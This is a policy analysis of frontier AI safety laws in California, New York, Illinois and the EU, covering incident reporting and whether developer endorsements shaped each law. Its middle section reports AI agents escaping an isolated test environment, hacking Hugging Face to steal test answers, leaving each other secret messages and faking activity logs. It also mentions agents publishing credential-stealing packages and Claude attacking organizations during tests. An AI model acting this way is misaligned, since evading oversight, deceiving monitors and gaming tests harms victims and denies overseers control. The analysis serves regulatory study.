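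## Whether the new rules have changed what developers do

The new laws mostly turned what leading developers already did voluntarily into legal duties. Such laws may change nothing, or they may stop companies from abandoning their promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. The evidence so far covers 11 months of California's SB 53 and four months of the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers. At least one developer has published the framework that California requires, and OpenAI has reported a serious incident to European regulators. But there is little evidence that either law has changed a decision about training or releasing a model.

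### Frameworks and compliance in California

SB 53 required little that was new from the leading developers. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and real cases, reproduces the law's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), 13 days before the law took effect. Its voluntary policy had been public since 2023, so the new document changed the company's legal position more than its practice, because California can now seek a penalty if Anthropic breaks the framework.

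SB 53 has not clearly stopped companies from weakening their safety commitments. In 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic changed many of the goals in its voluntary policy from firm commitments to public targets. That policy is separate from the framework Anthropic published under the law, so the revision does not show that the company's legal duties shrank. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute had warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments.

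Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this weakness in 2025. SB 53 lets a company drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, or write that it does almost nothing about a risk it considers unimportant. The law does require a large developer to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes dropping a commitment easier to notice and perhaps more embarrassing.

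Outsiders also have trouble checking whether developers follow their frameworks. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* had concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", while serious regulation would need verified compliance.

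Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that SB 53 should serve the more modest aim of producing evidence that helps governments write better laws later. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. One coauthor has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

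If the rules are meant to produce evidence, little of it has reached the public. The statute's text on Counsel Stack exempts incident reports and employees' reports to the state from California's public records law. The public gets only a yearly summary of incidents, so it may have to wait until 2027 even for a count. A whistleblower's complaint could also be under investigation without anyone outside the state government or the company knowing.

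Officials may not be learning much either. The state receives summaries of large developers' risk assessments for models used internally, but the law does not require any particular assessment, so a company that looks less closely has less to report. Developers also have little guidance on what a useful report would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four subjects: what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards it has, and who is responsible for it.

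The compute threshold leaves another gap, because SB 53's duties on new models and incidents apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken some action on AI, though not all of it concerns SB 53. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office had just sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, but that was about sexual images its chatbot had produced without people's consent. He has since announced an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. The investigation does not establish that OpenAI broke SB 53, and the attack itself shows why a violation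 would be hard to establish.

### What the law required after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one it had not released. It switched off some safeguards for the test and kept the agents in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

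*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the attack against the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these.

The fourth category is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether each condition had been met, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

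The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.

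That leaves the question of catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited damage, but hundreds of agents evading their developer and jointly hacking a company seems like fairly good evidence that something worse could happen. But the developer judges this first, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't have to file a report.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators at the August 10 hearing that OpenAI did not have to report the attack because it "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the state's conclusion may be worth revisiting. The reporting duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not made clear whether the unreleased model exceeded that limit.

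The table shows what each law would require of OpenAI. The dates assume that OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on July 21, the day it announced it. If OpenAI knew earlier, the deadlines were earlier too.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | Yes | No, duties start in January 2027 | Yes, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2 |
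| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Whether the attack qualifies | Doubtful; a state official said no | Doubtful, because the definition is the same | Doubtful under the Act's wording; probably yes under the code |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; five days under the code |
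| Latest date | August 5 | July 24, had the law applied | July 26 under the code |
| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, short description | Similar basic details | "Relevant information" about the incident |

California has a shorter, 24-hour deadline for some urgent dangers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, but the danger at Hugging Face was to its computers and data.

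Wiener told Mission Local that he believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have come closer to covering it than the final law, because it applied to some cases in which a model acts without a user's request.

### The disputed definition in the AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to do so.

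The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote its definition of the term for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses. They added the rules for general-purpose models later and never adapted the definition. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers seem to read "property" here as physical objects. On that reading, a cyberattack that damages only data is not a serious incident.

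The Commission has tried to close this gap through guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers such breaches. Neither document binds the courts, and the guidelines could be read to cover only attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights, and not attacks by one. LawAI prefers the broader interpretation because the guidelines' examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment. It also argues that the purpose of the reporting duty is to alert regulators to dangers they could not otherwise see.

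Another dispute is whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on July 9, before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act, including the other model's part in it. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for reporting nothing.

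OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects the unclear definition is at least part of the reason. It wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count as incidents, and to consider protecting companies from penalties for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do.

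Regulators may therefore have learned about one attack through the AI Act, but not about at least one other. Even the report on Hugging Face may not show that the law had an effect, since OpenAI also disclosed that attack publicly and might have told the Commission anyway.

Most of what the public learned came from the companies and from investigators OpenAI had let in. OpenAI limited the investigators, METR and Redwood, to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Nathan Calvin of Encode said their report was good but left out "OpenAI's organizational failures". A regulator with power to demand records could investigate such failures.

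### The European inquiries

Since August 2 the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of annual sales. It could fine a company with $10 billion in sales up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude got onto the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the attacks had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

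The companies have a serious defense, because the Act exempts research and the attacks happened during internal tests. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiries. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. OpenAI may have another argument, because the attack on Hugging Face took place before the Commission gained the power to fine.

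If the Commission wins that argument, developers would have a strong reason to change how they contain models during testing, well before release. If it loses, much of the most dangerous work could fall outside the Act.

### Decisions about training and release

OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The incident and the attention it received prompted this change, rather than the new rules. Similarly, Anthropic suspended foreign access to two of its models in June because the Commerce Department ordered it to, and the department had no frontier AI law to enforce.

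SB 53 and the AI Act could still be influencing decisions in ways that are hard to see. A company may test a model for longer because it has to publish the results, or drop a risky plan because its lawyers object. This influence would show up in internal records of delayed releases, with the reasons given at the time, and in comparisons of how developers handle models above and below the legal thresholds.

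The laws did not cover the summer's attacks, and that gap has affected politics more clearly than the laws have affected developers. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, ordering officials to recommend changes. He asked them to consider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model, outside verification of safety frameworks, a "kill switch", and independent evaluators based inside the companies.

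LawAI then sent detailed proposals. It wants developers to report stolen weights, escapes from control and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not anyone is harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services could compel testimony, examine the systems involved and add new kinds of reportable incident without a new law. Arnold and Llerena had made some of the same arguments in July, two months before the governor's order, though by September legislators and OpenAI were also calling for changes.

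*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which go well beyond disclosure. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These powers would directly affect decisions that SB 53 leaves to developers.

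Newsom said on December 1 that four legislators have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom plans another order so that agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Becerra will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session so that the new laws can take effect immediately.

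## Whether the wins depended on a developer's endorsement

Anthropic supported all three state laws on frontier AI, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the one it once resisted. These positions don't settle whether outside organizations need a frontier developer's endorsement to get a safety measure passed, or whether an endorsement is enough to ensure that it passes. Endorsement here means public support for a specific measure before its adoption.

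### Ten decisions compared

The last row of the table differs from the others because outside organizations opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, so its failure counts as a win for them.

| Episode | Developers' positions beforehand | Endorsement and decision | Organized opposition | Outcome | What remained of the original proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 reporting threshold | Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper that suggested the figure | No known endorsement before President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 | No known campaign before the signing | In force until January 2025 | Reporting; RAND's stricter duties became disclosure |
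| British institute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to testing but refused to share model weights | Pledges by June 2023; launch in November | Some civil society groups disliked the summit's focus | Founded | Testing, with voluntary access |
| American institute | Anthropic wanted more money for testing at NIST | Request in April 2023; launch in November | House members questioned its grants after the launch | Founded | Testing, with voluntary access and new duties to help industry |
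| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic lukewarm; xAI's Elon Musk mildly in favor | Musk spoke up before the veto on September 29, 2024 | 165 companies and organizations | Passed, then vetoed | Nothing at the time; parts returned in SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI critical; accounts of Meta differ | Anthropic on September 8, 2025; final votes on September 12 and 13 | Nine business groups | Law | Safety frameworks and incident reports; no audits |
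| RAISE Act as passed | No known endorsement; some developers commented on drafts | Final votes on June 12, 2025 | Trade groups sought a veto | Passed both chambers | Release ban; no audits or whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act as enacted | AI companies wanted it closer to SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support at the signing on December 19, 2025 | Trade groups and an investor-backed ad campaign | Law | 72-hour deadline; no release ban, much lower fines |
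| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor | Both testified before the Senate vote on May 21, 2026 | TechNet, American Innovators Network and others | Law | Yearly audits, with the main duties delayed to 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Google, Meta and Microsoft objected to drafts | Companies signed after publication on July 10, 2025 | Trade groups and the US mission to the EU | In use | Outside testing, with exemptions; less publication |
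| Moratorium on state laws | Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it; Anthropic against | Amodei opposed it in June 2025; Senate vote on July 1 | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety and AI safety groups | Defeated, 99–1 | Nothing |

The entry on lobbying for the moratorium is based on a Financial Times report that Transformer summarized. Encode's coalition against the moratorium included more than 200 organizations, according to TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law* (2025).

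### Whether endorsement is necessary

New York provides the clearest evidence that a developer's endorsement wasn't necessary. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, although no developer is known to have endorsed it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times they supported the final law. By then, Governor Hochul and the sponsors had settled the text, though the companies may have reassured her privately beforehand. Most of the text also came from SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had endorsed three months earlier, so New York may have benefited from that endorsement without needing a new one.

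The 10^26 threshold and the EU code are also evidence that the wins didn't require a developer's endorsement, though weaker evidence. No developer is known to have endorsed the executive order before Biden signed it, but its reporting duty would have been a small burden on developers. The European drafters made outside testing the default despite industry objections, but they wanted companies to sign the code, so they had to consider what companies would accept.

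The record supports a weaker claim, that at least one large developer supported each of the three state laws by the time it took effect or a governor signed it. The table lists no binding law that every large developer opposed to the end. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act came closest. Both passed their legislatures, but one governor vetoed SB 1047 and another had most of the RAISE Act rewritten. Perhaps governors are less willing than legislatures to act without developers' consent. Two bills are too few to establish this, and both would have banned some releases, which the governors may have disliked regardless of what developers thought.

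### Whether endorsement is sufficient

SB 1047 and the moratorium both suggest that a developer's endorsement is not enough to get a measure enacted. SB 1047 failed despite Musk's support, though his support was mild and he was an unusual ally. The moratorium is better evidence because it failed even though several of the richest developers wanted it.

Another example comes from Illinois, where OpenAI supported SB 3444 (not in the table), the rival bill that would have shielded developers from liability for most catastrophes. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that this protection would have covered cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Munis that OpenAI's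 approach was "pretty indefensible".

Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Illinois instead enacted SB 315 as its frontier law, which requires safety plans and incident reports like those in SB 3261 but creates no new civil liability. Neither company got its first choice, and both then supported the bill that passed.

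Even in California, Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic (2025) asked that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators be able to update the rules. Three days earlier, legislators had removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Anthropic therefore may not have asked for every cut made before it endorsed the bill.

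One developer's endorsement is therefore not enough. The table can't show whether the whole industry's endorsement would be enough, because the industry never united behind any of these measures.

### One developer's support and the industry's

The industry's position on SB 53 is hard to establish. Government Technology describes Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. But according to Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*, OpenAI signaled its opposition to California's approach without naming the bill. Before Newsom signed SB 53, Meta's spokesman called it "a step in that direction", meaning toward regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation (TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). Meta may have changed its mind as the bill got weaker, or softened its tone once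 the bill was likely to become law.

Companies can also leave opposition to trade groups. Gizmodo notes that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to trade groups that opposed SB 53. Some members may be glad to have a trade group make an unpopular argument for them, so counting only the companies' own statements would understate their opposition. But a member may also disagree with its trade group, so not every letter from a group can be treated as its members' view.

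The same division was more visible in Illinois. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315, while the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies, objected to the cost of audits. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, complained that audits broke an understanding that the three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than startups, although the $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost all startups for now.

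A divided industry may still help a bill's sponsors. If one large developer says it can comply, legislators have less reason to believe a trade group that says nobody can. This would make an endorsement useful even if it changed few votes.

### Endorsing a bill and supplying its content

A developer can affect a law without saying anything about it, because legislators can copy what the developer already does, as they largely did in SB 53.

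That bill would probably have passed without Anthropic's endorsement. But if neither Anthropic nor any other developer had ever published a safety framework, Wiener would have had to ask companies for something untried, and opponents could have argued more convincingly that it was impractical. That might have changed the law far more than the lack of an endorsement. A law might still have passed, though, because METR helped develop the idea of such frameworks and another organization could have proposed them to legislators directly.

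Whether developers endorsed a law did not always depend on whether it copied existing practices. New York's law copied many, but developers endorsed it only at the end. In Illinois, developers endorsed a duty that was at least partly new. Anthropic said the Illinois bill built on practices that leading developers already followed voluntarily, according to WAND, a local television station. That is true of safety frameworks but more doubtful for yearly compliance audits. The trade groups' main objection, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights summarizes it, was that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. If the groups were right, few developers could already have been having such audits.

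### Concessions made before anyone endorses a bill

Developers may also influence a bill that none of them supports, because sponsors can remove provisions early to avoid a fight. SB 1047 changed this way before it reached Newsom. The first version would have required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53*. The version he vetoed called for an assessment and reasonable safeguards, and banned release only if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

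New York's legislators left some of the California bill's most disputed provisions out of the RAISE Act from the start. According to the National Law Review, the act did not require a way to shut a model down and did not make companies liable if they only built on another developer's frontier model. Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta, still urged Hochul to veto it.

The best record of such concessions comes from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed lower penalties and the removal of audits among the changes. Organized opposition was much smaller than the year before, when San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047. The committee listed five opponents of SB 53 and four groups that would oppose it unless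 legislators amended it. The actual drop was somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, since one trade group can represent hundreds of companies. The committee also warned that some groups might not have updated their positions.

Concessions reduced the opposition but did not end it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for more. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer, "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy."

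Early concessions make it harder to judge how much of a proposal survived. If the sponsors had already removed the provisions developers most opposed, a bill can pass almost unchanged and still reflect developers' wishes. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point about Illinois, telling Schweikert that SB 315 built on what lawmakers thought was "politically achievable". But sponsors can also ask for more than they expect to get, so a provision they drop may be one they included only to trade away. If so, the final text is closer to what they wanted than it looks.

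The sponsors' first private drafts would help distinguish these possibilities. In New York, Alex Bores sent the leading AI companies a draft in the autumn of 2024. Comparing that draft with the companies' replies and the bill he introduced would show what he changed before there was a public text to oppose.

### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists have the same difficulty with other lobbies. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews three methods, each with its own biases.

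Researchers who use **process tracing** follow a group's request through to a decision, looking at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and whether the text then changed. Dür thinks this method tends to underestimate influence because private meetings leave gaps in the record, which a researcher may mistake for a lack of influence. Officials may also give way before anyone lobbies them. His example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction to any reform.

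The EU code and New York's law are the best cases for process tracing. The European drafters published successive drafts with some of their reasons, and Hochul's marked-up copy of the RAISE Act shows what she wanted before the final negotiations. SB 53 has dated amendments, but the available record does not connect most of them to particular companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, leaves another gap because its feedback form promised that the group would neither publish individual responses nor attribute them.

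Schweikert reports that Illinois's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans requested or recommended the Illinois amendments, but not which of them asked for which change. The votes on the moratorium are public, but Senator Blackburn's private discussions are not. The record is thinnest for the executive order and the two institutes because the important drafts remain unpublished. Newsom's veto message gives his reasons for rejecting SB 1047, though he may have had others.

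**Attributed influence** means asking people who was influential. It is simple and can capture private lobbying, but it measures reputation. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking rivals. Dür found in earlier work on European trade policy that nonprofits and businesses each complained that the other had more power. Google and civil society groups made much the same complaint over the EU code.

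Every case in the table has some evidence of this kind, such as Encode's account of SB 53 or the reports that RAND helped draft the executive order. But there has been no systematic survey in which developers, officials and outside organizations answered the same questions about the same decision. Illinois would be a good place to start one, because its legislators, advocates and lobbyists could still remember the details.

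**Preference attainment** compares the final policy with what a group wanted. A formula that Dür describes subtracts the distance between the group's goal and the final policy from the distance between its goal and the starting position:

|goal − starting position| − |goal − final policy|

In New York, the bill's sponsors wanted developers to report incidents within three days. Hochul proposed 15 days, but the final law requires reports within three, so the deadline moved 12 days toward the sponsors' goal. The legislature's bill had a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, and the final law set it at $1 million. Hochul's draft probably had California's limit, which is also $1 million. If so, the maximum fine did not move from her draft toward the legislature's figure.

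These figures measure how far Hochul moved. Compared with the June bill, the sponsors lost a lot on fines and nothing on the deadline. The figures also can't be added together, because the sponsors may care much less about a shorter deadline than about losing the release ban.

The method works best for the state bills and the EU code, where researchers can compare specific requests with the final text. Alstott's Senate testimony allows a rougher comparison for the executive order. The Tony Blair Institute's plan for a national laboratory gives only a broad standard for judging the British institute, and there is no single outside proposal to compare with the American institute. The method is of little use for the moratorium because hundreds of organizations and officials asked for the same result and got it.

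Dür recommends combining preference attainment with other methods because it tends to overestimate influence, although the methods may give conflicting answers. For SB 53, the sponsors look weak under preference attainment, but under process tracing they get credit for the expert report that followed their failed bill.

### Why ten decisions are not enough

The ten rows are not independent, so one developer's position could have affected the outcome in several of them. New York copied most of California's law, and Illinois borrowed from both. Britain and the United States probably coordinated the launch of their institutes, and Biden signed the executive order in the same week.

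SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, state and governor, but the second bill was also much weaker, had an expert report behind it and was partly the work of the governor's own staff. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Any of these differences might explain why Newsom signed SB 53, with or without Anthropic's support.

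The outcome can also depend on a single governor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's. If another governor had been willing to sign the June version, New York might have had a release ban that no developer was known to support. The case would then look like strong evidence that wins don't require a developer's endorsement, even though the outside organizations had done nothing differently.

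The timing of endorsements is another problem, since developers may support a bill because they expect it to pass. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when it was already likely to pass. Illinois is a better case for endorsement having an effect, because OpenAI told senators in April 2026 that it was open to aligned state laws, before Senator Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on May 13. Still, SB 315 passed both chambers almost unanimously, so the endorsements probably influenced the text or the size of the majority more than whether it passed.

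The selection of cases may also hide developers' power. Bills that legislators abandoned after a private warning from a company don't attract the attention that well-known laws and vetoes do. Dür warns that studies of formal European proposals have the same weakness, because they miss ideas that lobbies stopped before the Commission proposed anything.

Studies of larger numbers of decisions give some reason to doubt that business support is usually essential. Dür describes an American project on 98 policy issues in which business was only slightly more successful than other groups, and money was a weak predictor of success. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) uses the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors and reports that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. Business did better when there was little conflict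 between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

The EU code caused plenty of conflict, but Parliament did not vote on it. The 2015 findings therefore suggest that companies would do better on the code than on ordinary European laws, which fits the complaint by members of Parliament about last-minute cuts. But the findings may not apply well to frontier AI, because a few developers hold much of the technical information that officials need, which is less true of many other industries.

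A better study would cover every frontier AI bill introduced since 2023, including those that died in committee. It would record each developer's position when the bill was introduced and again before the vote, to separate early supporters from companies that backed the bill once it looked likely to pass. California's proposed limits on using AI to design more powerful AI could be a harder test than any case in the table, because they could restrict work that leading developers consider central to their progress. If all of those developers oppose the limits and California still enacts them, even the weaker claim about consent will be wrong.
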